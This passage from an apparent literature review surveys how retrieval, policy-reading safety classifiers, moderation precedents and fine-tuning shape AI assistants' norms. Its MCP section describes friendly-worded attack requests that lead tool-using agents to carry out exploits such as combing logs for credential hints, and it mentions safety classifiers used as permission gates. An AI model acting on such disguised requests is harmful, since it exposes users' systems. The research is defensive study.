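Retrieval has done better where the store matches the task closely. *ValuesRAG* (Seo, Yuan and Bu, 2025) builds its store from the World Values Survey, which asks people around the world about topics such as trust, religion and politics. For each of 97,221 respondents, a language model wrote separate summaries of the person's values and demographic details, such as country, age, education and social class. To predict how a new person would answer a question about values, the software finds the 100 respondents with the most similar demographic details and reranks them. It then gives the values of the best matches to a model that reasons before answering.

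Seo and colleagues tested the method on six other surveys, covering Europe, the United States, China, India, Latin America and Africa. It consistently outperformed asking the model directly, telling it to play a person with the given background, and showing it a few examples. This is evidence that a model can use retrieved descriptions of values when they concern the right kind of person. The design probably explains some of the contrast with NORMCRAFT. Almost any respondent closely resembles some of the 97,000 others, and the retriever matched people on facts that help to predict the answer. A search by wording may instead find a norm about the right country but the wrong occasion.

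However, the method retrieves a description of what similar people believe, not a standard that anyone has adopted for the system. Correctly predicting that a respondent disapproves of divorce does not settle what an assistant should tell that person about divorce. The tests also measure how well the system predicts survey answers, which is closer to giving it an exam than to observing how it behaves.

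### Classifiers that read a policy

More direct evidence about written rules comes from safety classifiers, models that label content as permitted or forbidden. A conventional classifier learns from thousands of labelled examples without being given the policy that the labellers followed. If the policy changes, developers must relabel the examples and retrain the classifier. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presented two openly downloadable models that instead take a written policy and a piece of content as inputs, reason about them and return a verdict. A gaming forum could write its own policy on posts about cheating and revise it without retraining the model.

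Following a policy is a trained skill. OpenAI developed its policy-reading approach in an internal tool called Safety Reasoner, which it trained by rewarding verdicts that matched those of human experts. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which a model had several policies in its prompt and had to classify each text correctly under all of them. Safety Reasoner succeeded on 52.2 percent of texts, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b on 46.3 percent, and the general-purpose model from which OpenAI made gpt-oss-safeguard-120b on 32.5 percent. OpenAI also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can beat a model that reads the policy, so being able to change the policy without retraining may mean some loss of accuracy.

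*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) gives strong evidence that the text of the policy affects these verdicts. Five models judged the same 200 records of AI agents at work, once under a strict policy and once under a lenient one that covered the same risks. Depending on the model, between 32 and 71 percent of verdicts changed. Of the 516 changes, 515 went from "unsafe" under the strict policy to "safe" under the lenient one, as they should.

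Weng and colleagues also reworded policies, and three annotators confirmed that each rewording kept the original meaning. For three of the four smaller models, moving the exceptions into a section at the front changed between 6 and 9 percent more verdicts than rerunning the same prompt. The researchers conclude that models react with "comparable strength" to real and cosmetic changes, but the effects differ so much in size that this conclusion is hard to support. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in the test, changed its verdicts no more often after a rewording than after a rerun. Adding irrelevant details such as version numbers and audit dates changed between 2.5 and 10.5 percent of the smaller models' verdicts, mostly towards "unsafe", though some of this was ordinary variation between runs. An operator who keeps a revision history for each rule would be better off leaving it out of the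 prompt.

Some classifiers are not built to follow a policy supplied as context. *AdaGuard* (2026) notes that Qwen3Guard, a widely available safety model, uses its own fixed list of forbidden categories even when it receives a different policy. Newer models are designed to avoid this. In *SingGuard* (2026), for example, an operator can narrow, extend or replace the active rules at the time of use, and the model is trained to base each decision on the rules that are active.

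### Long policies and exceptions

Policies with many interacting rules are much harder to apply than a single standard. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) gave models 1,000 conversations between users and chatbots and asked which rules of a policy each conversation violated. The easiest policies had about 16 independent rules. The next level had about 29 rules, including exceptions, which can excuse a violation, and conditions, which can make acceptable conduct a violation. The hardest level restated such policies using invented concepts, so that models could not rely on what they had learned in training. An answer counted as exactly right only if it named every violated rule and no others.

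| Model and method | Independent rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy at once | 54.0 | 35.3 | 12.9 |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8 | 51.5 | 12.1 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy at once | 38.6 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5 | 42.3 | 8.0 |

*Percent of conversations with exactly the right set of violated rules.*

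The scoring is strict, so a model can score low while judging most rules correctly. A model that judged each of 29 rules correctly 96.5 percent of the time, with independent errors, would get the whole set right in only about 36 percent of conversations, which is close to GPT-5.5's result on the middle level. The drop in scores on invented concepts is more worrying for a store of house rules, because it suggests that models rely on familiar ideas of what is harmful and do worse when a policy departs from them. The results date from June 2026, and newer models may do better.

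The results for one rule at a time show what good retrieval could contribute. The researchers gathered the parts of the policy that bore on each rule, so the model only had to judge whether the conversation violated it. On the middle level, the safeguard model's score rose from 2.0 to 42.3 percent. It could apply most of the rules but could not work out from the full text how they fitted together. A retriever that delivered a rule along with its exceptions would help with this, but one that delivered the rule alone would make the problem worse.

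Zhang and colleagues also found that, with independent rules, models often matched a keyword and overlooked who had said it or whether the speaker had denied it. With exceptions, models tended to rely on one phrase that seemed to trigger the exception and miss other details that ruled it out. An assistant that made this mistake could treat "she would never mind" as the consent that ruling E requires. A past ruling that rejected a similar claim might correct the mistake better than another line of policy would.

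According to *LPG* (2026), a classifier that reads its policy needs no retraining when the policy changes, but it has to work out which clauses apply for each case. *Jev-Guard* (2026) makes this a separate step, in which its model moves down a tree of policies on subjects such as privacy and cybersecurity to select the applicable one before judging the case under it. On 7,033 test cases, the model selected the right branch 93.1 percent of the time and had a safety accuracy of 93.7 percent.

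A classifier that judges conduct can also control it if software lets the classifier block an agent's actions. *Jev-Guard* tests its model as a permission gate in an agent system and reports no policy violations. It also reports none with the slower language model used for comparison, so the trial shows that such a gate can work, but not how it performs on cases hard enough to cause failures.

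## Do past rulings guide decisions better than written rules?

In several tests on content moderation, past rulings guided decisions better than written rules did. The advantage depends on how the system uses the rulings, and a detailed policy can work as well. One reason to expect an advantage is that general rules leave many cases unsettled. A gaming forum may ban "excessive self-promotion" without saying whether a link to a free map pack is excessive. Its moderators have probably decided dozens of similar cases, and those decisions show what they consider excessive.

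Fairly recent models still struggle when they have only the rules. In *PluRule*, Kachwala, Truong and colleagues (2026) gave models comments from 1,989 Reddit communities, along with each community's rules, and asked which rule, if any, each comment broke. Half the comments broke none, so a program that always answered "no rules broken" would score 50 percent. GPT-5.2, the strongest model tested, scored at most 57.7 percent. It did fairly well on standards that most communities share, such as civility (69 percent), but scored below 50 percent on local judgments, such as what counts as a low-effort contribution (43 percent). In one case, a user told an opponent "You must work for Dell" and then insulted Dell. The moderators had enforced a local rule against calling people paid shills, but the model chose the general rule about respect.

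Some of these errors may come from the labels. Kachwala and colleagues counted a comment as compliant if no moderator had acted on it, but moderators overlook some violations. Moderators also disagree with one another, as *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) documents for Reddit. When they disagree, no reading of the rules can predict every decision, and a store of their past decisions will contain the same disagreements.

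### Case law grounding, step by step

Chen and Zhang (2025), in *Case Law Grounding*, proposed a method that decides new cases from past ones without consulting the rules. A retriever first fetches the 15 past cases whose embeddings are most similar to that of the new case. A person or a language model then judges whether each past case's decision should count. If a language model is judging, it sees each past case in a separate prompt, along with its recorded decision and the new case, and answers "relevant" or "not relevant". Finally, a program adopts the most common decision among the selected cases.

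If two decisions are equally common, the program adopts the one from the selected case closest to the new case. If the model selects nothing, the program uses the decision from the closest of all 15 retrieved cases. The model only chooses which old cases apply, and the program determines the outcome from them mechanically.

Suppose a user of the gaming forum writes, "I made a free map pack for this game, link in my profile." The retriever fetches 15 past comments, and the model marks six as relevant.

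| Rank by similarity | Past comment | Decision | Relevant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks where to find free maps | Kept | No |
| 2 | Links to the commenter's own free mod | Removed | Yes |
| 3 | Answers a question by linking to the commenter's own game | Kept | Yes |
| 5 | Links to the commenter's own free guide | Kept | Yes |
| 8 | Advertises the commenter's video channel | Removed | Yes |
| 9 | Links to the commenter's own free translation | Kept | Yes |
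| 12 | Invites readers to the commenter's chat server | Removed | Yes |
| The other eight | Various remarks about maps | Mixed | No |

Of the six selected comments, three stayed up and three came down. Comment 2 is the closest of the six, so its decision breaks the tie and the forum removes the new comment. Comment 1 is even closer, but it has no effect because the model judged it irrelevant. If the model had judged every comment irrelevant, comment 1 would have decided the case and the map pack would have stayed.

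The outcome also depends on k, the number of retrieved cases. With k = 10, comment 12 drops out and the forum keeps the new comment by three votes to two. With k = 5, it keeps the comment by two votes to one. With k = 3, the vote is tied one to one, and comment 2 breaks the tie in favour of removing the new comment. With k = 1, the only retrieved case is irrelevant, so the fallback applies and the new comment stays.

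These precedents are binding in that the system must derive its decision from them. A court's use of precedent is more demanding. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) explains that a precedent binds only if its key facts are legally similar to those of the new case, and that the binding part is the legal rule behind the judgment, which courts seldom label as such. Chen and Zhang instructed the model to treat a past decision as relevant if the new comment "exhibits some similarities" to the old one. The channel advertisement and the chat invitation meet this loose standard, although a lawyer for the map maker would argue that both differ from the new case in a way that matters. A court also wouldn't decide by counting cases.

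### The test on five groups

Chen and Zhang tested the method on three Reddit communities and two groups of raters. For Reddit, the task was to predict whether moderators had kept or removed a comment. The raters had scored social media posts for toxicity from 1 to 5, and the task was to predict each group's average score, rounded to a whole number. Both groups had often seen toxic posts, but only one had been a target of them. For comparison, other participants and the same language model, gpt-4-turbo-preview, decided the cases from written rules. The rules were each community's published guidelines for the Reddit comments and a list of signs of toxicity for the social media posts.

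| Group | Gain for people | Gain for the language model |
|---|---|---|
| r/Games | 16.0 | 32.9 |
| r/Coronavirus | 23.3 | 23.9 |
| r/AmItheAsshole | 3.3 (not significant) | 10.6 (not significant) |
| Raters who had seen toxic posts | 16.7 | 23.6 |
| Raters who had also been targets | 19.1 | 20.8 |

*Accuracy with binding precedents minus accuracy with written rules, in percentage points.*

The gains are large and appear in both people and the model, but the human samples were small. The 95 participants each judged ten cases, and the result for people on r/Coronavirus comes from a single set of ten comments. Its p-value of 0.045 is just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

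The design of the toxicity test also favoured precedents, because both groups of raters had the same written list, while the past scores came from the group whose judgment the system had to predict. A handful of past scores can show that one group tends to score a crude joke 2 and another scores it 3, which a list of warning signs can't convey. An employer that wrote a separate, detailed policy for each group might gain less from adding precedents.

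Accuracy here means agreement with what moderators or raters had decided. The method treats past decisions as sound, so it will reproduce the moderators' bad habits along with their good ones unless someone overrules the old cases. However, it lists the cases behind each outcome, which an auditor could inspect.

Chen and Zhang also simulated smaller values of k by keeping only the first k selected cases. Their abstract calls larger windows beneficial, but they found no consistent relationship between k and accuracy, and no significant difference between neighbouring values. Accuracy levelled off at k = 3 or k = 5 for some groups, but was still rising at k = 10 for r/Games. Accuracy was erratic at k = 1 and k = 3, partly because such small windows sometimes held no case with the right outcome. A developer could reasonably start with 10 or 15 cases and check whether fewer would be enough.

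### Binding precedents and mere examples

The participants who worked from past cases marked which of the 15 cases applied and then gave their own decision, which could depart from those cases. Chen and Zhang could therefore compare the mechanical tally with what the same people decided after seeing the cases as examples.

In the four groups where binding precedents were significantly more accurate than the written rules, people's own decisions were not (p-values from 0.27 to 0.64), even though these people had the relevant cases in front of them and had said which ones applied. The gain appeared when the tally overrode their final judgment. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the legal counterpart of this effect, in which following precedent narrows the range of readings a judge may adopt.

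r/AmItheAsshole, where users ask strangers to judge their personal conflicts, showed the opposite pattern. People's own decisions beat the rules by 20.0 points (p = 0.020), and the tally did not beat them significantly. Chen and Zhang suggest that this community tolerates ambiguous comments, such as stories that sound invented, which leaves less for precedents to settle. It may also be that its moderators weigh considerations that a count of similar cases misses. Either way, binding precedents are not always the better choice.

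The evidence for binding is suggestive at best. Chen and Zhang report no direct test of the tally against people's own decisions. In samples this small, one method can beat the rules by a statistically significant margin while another does not, even if the two methods hardly differ.

They also did not run this comparison on language models, because the past cases would not all fit in the model's context window. The gains of 20.8 to 32.9 points therefore come from a system in which the model only sorts cases and a program decides. Most systems that retrieve rulings, including the office assistant in the toy example, paste the rulings into the prompt and let the model decide. Newer models can read far longer prompts, so researchers have since been able to study that design.

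### What past cases do when the model decides

In *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) had models decide refund and claim requests under written policies. Each prompt contained the policy, the request and three past cases, and told the model to decide by applying the policy to the facts of the request. The researchers changed either the facts of the past cases or the decisions recorded for them. They chose close calls, requests that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved on some attempts and denied on others when given no past cases.

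One request was for a refund on a cooperative game from Steam, an online game shop. The customer had bought it nine days earlier and played for three hours, and an update had since removed the advertised cooperative mode. Steam guarantees refunds only for games played for less than two hours and reviews other requests individually. The researchers gave DeepSeek three past cases that were close variants of this request, each with a good reason for denial, such as 120 hours of play. When all three were recorded as denied, the model approved the new request in none of six attempts. When the researchers changed only those three decisions to "approve", it approved the request in all six and cited the similar past cases as a reason.

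The table gives DeepSeek's approval rates over all 65 requests, which fell under paraphrases of nine real policies.

| Decision recorded for the three past cases | Facts that support approval | Facts that support denial |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 44.1 | 73.6 |
| No decision shown | 33.1 | 59.2 |
| Denied | 5.6 | 28.7 |

*Percent of new requests approved. Without any past cases, the rate was 55.1 percent.*

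Recorded decisions make the same outcome more likely in a new case. Averaged over the two columns, changing "denied" to "approved" in the recorded decisions raises approval by 41.7 points. The increase was 32.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, and 30.9 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 on a separate set of invented policies.

The facts of past cases have the opposite effect. When the prompt leaves out the decisions, showing cases that deserve approval leads to 26.2 fewer approvals per hundred than showing cases that deserve denial. Yao and colleagues suggest that the request looks weaker beside cases that deserve approval. For example, a customer who played for three hours stands out next to three who each played for less than two. This reasoning can be sound, as when a lawyer distinguishes a precedent, but it doesn't always lead to the right answer. The facts lowered approval by 24.6 points on requests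 that three human annotators agreed to approve, about as much as on requests the annotators would have denied (23.3 points).

In a correct store, the decisions match the facts, so the two effects partly cancel out. DeepSeek's approval rate was 44.1 percent with three correctly approved cases and 28.7 percent with three correctly denied ones, a difference of only 15.4 points. Both rates are lower than its rate with no past cases, so adding correct precedents of either kind made it stricter.

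Chen and Zhang's method treats precedents as binding. An approved case either counts towards approving a new request or is left out of the tally. It cannot count against the request, even when its facts show exactly what the request lacks. This makes the method more predictable, but it also ignores some legitimate reasons for denial.

Recorded decisions had much less influence when the past cases were not near-copies of the request. In a separate run, Yao and colleagues gave each request the past cases written for a different request under the same policy. The effect of the decisions shrank from 42.7 to 9.0 points, while the effect of the facts remained at 22.3 points in the opposite direction. If the two effects add up, correctly approved cases of this kind would produce fewer approvals than correctly denied ones. A store of real decisions will contain many such cases, related to the request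 but not nearly identical to it. The researchers deliberately chose borderline requests, though, and DeepSeek's decisions changed little on requests it had consistently denied.

### Rules, rulings or both

An operator can use both written rules and past rulings. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) measured what past cases add when a model already has the written rules. It tested Jev and Laya, two models that read ordinary text and return a choice from a fixed list, with probabilities, instead of writing an answer. Each model had to choose which rule a post broke, if any. In one condition the model was given only the rules, and in another it was also given the five most similar past cases with their outcomes.

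| Test | Jev, rules only → with past cases | Laya, rules only → with past cases |
|---|---|---|
| Six large Reddit communities | 52.7 → 65.1 | 38.1 → 36.7 |
| PluRule test set | 48.4 → 53.6 | 35.8 → 37.1 |
| Facebook's hate-speech policy | 29.4 → 51.6 | 6.2 → 15.5 |

*Percent of answers exactly right.*

Jev improved in every test, and Laya improved much less or got slightly worse. Past cases, like written rules, therefore help only if the model can use them. The size of the store probably matters too. Each of the six large communities supplied at least 687 discussions, so most comments had close precedents. On the PluRule test set, the store held no past cases for more than half of the 1,989 communities, and Jev's gain was less than half as large.

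Giving the model past cases without written rules produced some high scores, partly because the task was easier. The model could then choose only among rules that the retrieved cases had broken. On the PluRule test set, Jev got 58.3 percent of answers exactly right with cases alone, more than with rules and cases together. But it identified the broken rule in only 26.5 percent of violations, compared with 43.9 percent when it had both. A system that relies on past rulings alone is likely to miss kinds of violations that nobody has ruled on.

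The strongest evidence against a general advantage for rulings comes from *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* by Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026). They labelled 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky under its policy, then had models moderate the posts using either the written policy or examples of past decisions. They scored the results with F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged posts that are violations) and recall (the share of violations that the model flags). On 1,000 randomly chosen posts, Gemini 3.5 scored 0.60 with the full policy and 0.59 with examples. Only about 27 of those posts were violations, too few for that difference to be meaningful. The examples, many of which included images, made moderation with the commercial models roughly three times as expensive.

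Several differences may explain why rulings did so much better in Chen and Zhang's test. Bluesky's policy was about 3,000 words long, with detailed exceptions, and those details raised F1 by up to 25 percent. A Reddit community's guidelines are usually shorter and vaguer. The examples in the Bluesky test were also only illustrations, with no tally to make decisions follow them. They were imperfect too, because they came from Bluesky's moderation service. When Majumdar and colleagues checked a sample of posts the service had flagged, they judged about one in six to be safe.

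The choice of examples matters to anyone building a retriever. The best results came from using the same ten typical violations in each category for every post. When the retriever instead fetched the violations most similar to each post, models flagged far too much and F1 fell sharply. The lopsided store, rather than similarity search itself, may explain the drop. The retrieved examples were all posts that Bluesky had flagged, and the ten safe examples came from a separate collection of posts by established organisations such as news outlets and universities. A model judging a crude but permissible joke would therefore find dozens of flagged jokes in its prompt and no permitted ones. Chen and Zhang's store included both kept and removed comments, so a retriever could find close matches of either kind. An employer that records only the occasions when its assistant should have refused would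 build a similarly lopsided store.

### Whose norms does an example carry?

All these methods select rulings by how similar their text is to the new request. Similar text doesn't show whether the people whose norms the system should follow agree about the case, or even care about it. A ruling on a question that divides the staff is a poor guide to their norms, even if it closely resembles the new request.

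*Spica* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2024) presents a retriever that takes this into account. Each scenario in its store holds a user's question, five kinds of response and individual people's ratings of each response, from 1 (inappropriate) to 5 (appropriate). The responses range from a polite refusal to a confident opinion. Because the store keeps individual ratings instead of one agreed verdict, the software can compute two measures for each group, both adapted from a 1960 theory of social norms.

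Stability measures how far the members of a group agree. For scenario s, response y and n raters,

stability(s, y) = −(1/n) Σₚ (rₚ(s, y) − r̄(s, y))²

where rₚ(s, y) is the rating by person p and r̄(s, y) is the group's average for that response. This is the variance of the ratings with a minus sign, so perfect agreement gives 0 and disagreement gives a negative number. The software averages it over the responses.

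Contrast measures how strongly each person distinguishes between the responses. For a person p and m responses,

contrast(s, p) = (1/m) Σᵧ (rₚ(s, y) − r̄ₚ(s))²

where r̄ₚ(s) is that person's average over the responses. Someone who gives every response the same rating has a contrast of 0. The software averages it over the people.

The following ratings are invented. To keep the arithmetic short, each scenario has two raters and three responses: a refusal, a survey of different views and a firm opinion.

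| Scenario | First rater | Second rater | Stability | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should I skip my uncle's funeral? | 1, 5, 3 | 2, 5, 2 | −0.17 | 2.33 |
| Which hymn suits a wedding? | 4, 4, 4 | 4, 4, 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Should schools teach religion? | 1, 5, 3 | 5, 1, 3 | −2.67 | 2.67 |

For the funeral question, the two raters differ by 1 on the refusal, by 0 on the survey of views and by 1 on the opinion. With two raters, the variance is the square of half the difference, so the variances are 0.25, 0 and 0.25. Their average is 0.17, which makes the stability −0.17. The first rater's scores average 3 and differ from that average by 2, 2 and 0, so that rater's contrast is (4 + 4 + 0)/3 = 2.67. The second rater's contrast is (1 + 4 + 1)/3 = 2, and the two contrasts average 2.33.

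The funeral question is the most useful example because both raters care how the assistant responds and largely agree on it. Choosing examples for stability alone would favour the hymn question, on which the raters agree perfectly because neither minds how the assistant responds. The schools question would be favoured if contrast were the only criterion, but the raters' strong preferences on it are opposed.

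To rank scenarios, the software combines both measures with textual similarity:

score = w₁ · similarity + w₂ · stability + w₃ · contrast + c

The researchers fitted the weights separately for each group. The score predicts how much the group's ratings of a stored scenario will differ from its ratings of responses to the new question. The retriever therefore picks scenarios with low scores, and most of the weights are negative. If the three scenarios above are equally similar to a new question, and w₂ and w₃ are both −1, the funeral question's score falls by 2.17 and the others' scores do not change. For the non-religious groups, similarity sometimes received a positive weight, so the most similar examples were often worse guides.

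### How much the better examples helped

Chen and colleagues tested the method on four groups of Americans: religious and non-religious Democrats and Republicans. They had 544 people rate responses for the store and for fitting the weights, and another 240 compare ways of presenting the examples. GPT-4o did best when each example showed the group's most and least preferred responses together. This fits the finding from the simulated café that models learn more from violations than from good conduct alone.

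In the final test, another 120 people rated answers to 75 new questions. GPT-4o wrote the answers with no examples, with examples chosen by similarity alone, or with examples chosen by SPICA.

| Group | Similarity alone | SPICA | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious Democrats | +0.11 | +0.10 | −0.01 |
| Non-religious Democrats | +0.13 | +0.05 | −0.08 |
| Religious Republicans | −0.07 | +0.09 | +0.16 |
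| Non-religious Republicans | −0.11 | +0.05 | +0.16 |

*Change in the average rating, on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with GPT-4o without examples.*

A gain of 0.16 is equivalent to about one answer in six rising by a single step, say from "undecided" to "somewhat appropriate", while the rest stay the same, which few users would notice. It is also SPICA's gain over a method that had made the answers worse for Republicans. Compared with using no examples, the two Republican groups gained only 0.09 and 0.05.

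The statistical evidence is also weak. The gain over similarity alone was significant for non-religious Republicans (p = 0.044) but not quite for religious ones (p = 0.051), and no method was significantly better across all four groups. The researchers set aside a third of the 120 participants for another comparison, which left at most about 20 people per group. The store guaranteed only two ratings per group for each scenario, so its measure of agreement within a group could come from just two people. With Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model, the examples made almost no difference. Nobody appears to have repeated the test with a current model.

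Both methods used examples that carried each group's own preferences. When the retriever chose by similarity, the examples improved the answers for Democrats and made them worse for Republicans. With SPICA, all four groups preferred the answers written with examples. Chen and colleagues connect this difference to earlier research that found liberal leanings in many language models. When they merged the four groups into one, choosing by similarity worked about as well as using the new measures. An employer with one set of norms for all its staff would therefore gain little from the extra ratings, but a service that has to follow different norms for different communities might benefit.

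## How does retrieval compare with fine-tuning?

A change to the stored examples can take effect within minutes, whereas fine-tuning takes hours of computing and often weeks of preparation. Which method changes behaviour more depends on the test. Retrieval did better in a study where the stored examples closely resembled the requests, but fine-tuning did better in longer conversations, and against disguised attacks when the prompt contained only a general policy. Using both usually worked at least as well as using either alone. Few studies have given the two methods the same data, and most of those used small models.

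### Early attempts to do without fine-tuning

A model that has only been pre-trained tends to continue a text rather than respond to it, so it may follow a question with more questions. Developers normally correct this with fine-tuning. *In-Context Alignment* (Han, 2023) tested retrieval instead. For each new request, a program searched 9,716 earlier requests, each paired with an answer from GPT-3.5, and put about nine of the most similar pairs into the prompt of an untuned Llama 2 model with 13 billion weights. GPT-4 compared the model's answers to 300 new requests with those of an older OpenAI model. Llama 2 won 11.4 percent of the comparisons without examples and 78.4 percent with them. Meta's fine-tuned version, which had learned from an estimated three million examples, won 84.1 percent.

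Randomly chosen examples raised the win rate to 62.9 percent, so most of the gain came from showing the model what an answer looks like. The system followed norms less reliably. When a user asked for a brutal insult with swearing, it refused on some attempts and complied on others. The five closest examples were two refusals and three ordinary answers, and Han suspected that this mixture caused the inconsistency.

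Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, got better results with fixed examples unrelated to the request than with retrieved ones. Their method, URIAL, puts the same written instructions and three carefully styled examples into every prompt. On a scale from 1 to 5, a small Llama 2 model averaged 4.33 with URIAL and 3.72 with examples retrieved from a store of 800,000. Its safety scores were 4.29 and 2.17. The instructions probably account for much of the difference, because only URIAL's prompt included instructions about refusing harmful requests. A larger Llama 2 model scored 4.88 on safety with those instructions and a single example about renewable energy.

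Lin and colleagues also compared Llama 2 before and after fine-tuning, token by token. In 77.7 percent of positions, the fine-tuned model's choice was also the untuned model's first choice. They concluded that fine-tuning mostly teaches a style. But even a few changed tokens can matter for norms. The tokens that changed included "sorry" and "cannot", and one such token near the start of an answer can determine whether the model refuses.

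Later tests were less favourable to untuned models. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) used MT-Bench, which scores answers to an opening question and a follow-up from 1 to 10. Llama-3-8B averaged 5.75 with URIAL, against 7.86 for its fine-tuned version. For GPT-4, the scores were 6.50 and 8.99. *In-context Learning vs. Instruction Tuning* (2025) found that fine-tuned models were also more robust in languages other than English, and that performance fell more with URIAL than with fine-tuning when the models were small.

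Zhao and colleagues then gave both methods the same examples. On the opening question, Mistral-7B scored almost the same with either method for up to 50 examples. Beyond 50, its score kept improving with fine-tuning. With Llama-3.1-8B, putting 3 to 30 examples in the prompt beat fine-tuning on the same number, and fine-tuning needed at least 2,000 examples to match that performance.

On the follow-up question, fine-tuning was clearly better. Adding examples to the prompt made the follow-up answers worse, eventually worse than the untuned model's answers with no examples. Every example was a single exchange, and the models seem to have copied that format. When the researchers added three examples with two exchanges each, Llama-3.1-8B's follow-up score rose from 5.31 to 6.43. A store of rulings could have the same weakness if every entry ends with the assistant's first reply, because no entry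 would show what to do when an employee keeps pressing for an answer.

### The same examples for retrieval and for training

Those tests measured general helpfulness, mostly in models without fine-tuning, but an employer will almost always start from a model that its developer has already fine-tuned. *Training-Free Refusal of MCP Exploits via Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Halloran, 2026) compared retrieval with further training on five such models, with one to 14 billion weights. The models acted as agents that could access a computer's files through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. Such agents often refuse an attack that mentions hacking but carry out the same attack when the wording is friendly. For example, one request politely asked the agent to look through a program's logs, which might contain hints about credentials.

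Halloran used GPT-4o to turn publicly recorded software attacks into 1,150 friendly requests and set aside 115 for testing. For each of the others, the preferred response was a refusal and the dispreferred response was the series of tool commands that would carry out the attack. The data also included 1,035 harmless requests, for which the preferred response used the right tools and the dispreferred response used the wrong ones.

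Halloran fine-tuned the models on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes preferred responses more likely relative to dispreferred ones, and with SafeDPO, a variant that also uses safety labels. The retrieval method, RAG-Pref, uses the same pairs without changing the weights. For each request, it retrieves the k most similar preferred responses and the k most similar dispreferred ones. It adds both sets to the prompt with an instruction to follow the preferred responses and avoid the dispreferred ones.

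| Model | Unaided | SafeDPO | RAG-Pref | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35 | 45 | 95 | 97 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 32 | 47 | 63 | 75 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 16 | 19 | 64 | 64 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 14 | 13 | 59 | 59 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 | 40 | 28 | 88 |

*Percent of attacks refused, averaged over ten attempts at each of the 115 requests.*

Retrieval raised refusals more than training did in every model except the smallest. Llama-3.1-8B refused 95 percent of the attacks with retrieval alone, while neither form of training raised the refusal rate above 47 percent in any model. The smallest model refused far more attacks with both methods together than with either alone, so training may have helped it use the examples.

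Halloran suggests that retrieval reminds a model of what it learned in training. That could explain the 1B model's result, but not those of the two DeepSeek models, which learned almost nothing from the training and still gained at least 45 points from retrieval. The examples in the prompt must have given them something that the training had not.

The dispreferred examples may be part of the reason. Ordinary retrieval, with preferred responses only, made two of the models refuse less often than they did unaided. Halloran also offers a proof. Let X be the request, P the preferred examples, D the dispreferred examples and Y the response. Then

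I(Y; P, D | X) = I(Y; P | X) + I(Y; D | X, P)

Here *I* is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The last term is positive whenever the dispreferred examples influence the response at all. But these examples could also make a harmful response more certain, so the proof doesn't explain why refusals increased. Halloran estimated that the dispreferred examples contributed less than one percent of the total information on two tests of general conversation.

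The study's main gap is that every test request was an attack, so a model that refused everything would have scored 100 percent. Halloran didn't measure how often the models wrongly refused harmless requests to use the tools. RAG-Pref improved scores on the conversation tests, but it used a different store there, so those scores are little evidence of how the store of attacks would affect ordinary office work. Halloran also left for future work how well RAG-Pref would hold up against attackers who know what the store contains.

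The stored attacks and the test attacks came from the same process, which probably made close matches easy to find. Training had the same advantage, however. Halloran also tried to improve the training, but nine other versions of the DPO objective did no better on the 1B model, and longer training did not help the 14B model. Supervised fine-tuning on the refusals might still have done better than preference training.

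### One set of precedents, used in both ways

*Customize Multi-modal RAI Guardrails with Precedent-based predictions* reports a smaller gap between retrieval and fine-tuning. It concerns images that may break one of 11 policies on subjects such as violence, deception and spam. Each precedent consists of an image, a caption, the policy, a verdict and the reasons for it. A model writes the caption and reasons. If its verdict is wrong, it criticises and revises its caption, then judges the image again. The precedent then enters the database only if the new verdict is right.

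The researchers used 16 images per policy and did not tell the model which policy a test image might break. LLaVA, an open model with 13 billion weights, had an F1 score of 0.552 with all the policies in its prompt, 0.613 with retrieved precedents, 0.653 after fine-tuning on the precedents, and 0.688 with both. The ranking varied by subject. Retrieval alone scored higher than fine-tuning on deception (0.717 to 0.658) but much lower on political content (0.351 to 0.599).

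The choice of model mattered as much as the method. GPT-4o scored 0.726 with retrieved precedents and no fine-tuning, which was higher than LLaVA's score with both precedents and fine-tuning. LLaVA overtook it only when the researchers supplied 640 images per policy. An organisation with a few dozen decisions may therefore do better to give precedents to a stronger model than to train a weaker one.

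The researchers also simulated the arrival of a new policy. They trained LLaVA on ten policies with 160 images each, then gave it 16 images for the eleventh. With both fine-tuning and retrieval, it scored 0.659 on the new policy, compared with 0.492 for a version fine-tuned on fixed policy definitions. The fixed-definition version was right more often when it flagged an image, but it found only 36 percent of the violations, while the combined system found 65 percent. Because the combined system used both methods, the result does not show how much retrieval contributed.

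### A policy in the prompt or in the weights

Developers can also start from a written policy without any examples. In *PolicyAlign*, Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of applying the same safety policy. One method put the policy in every prompt. Another fine-tuned the model on good answers that a stronger model wrote under the policy. Their own method, self-distillation, trains a model to behave as if the policy were in its prompt even when it isn't.

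A strong model such as GPT-5.4 first writes requests that would violate the policy. A filter keeps the requests on which the policy changes the model's answer most. The model then answers each of them without seeing the policy, while a second copy of the model reads the policy and computes what it would have written at each step. Training minimises the difference. In the notation used earlier, with q for the request, c for the policy and x₁ to xₙ for the tokens of the answer, the quantity to minimise is

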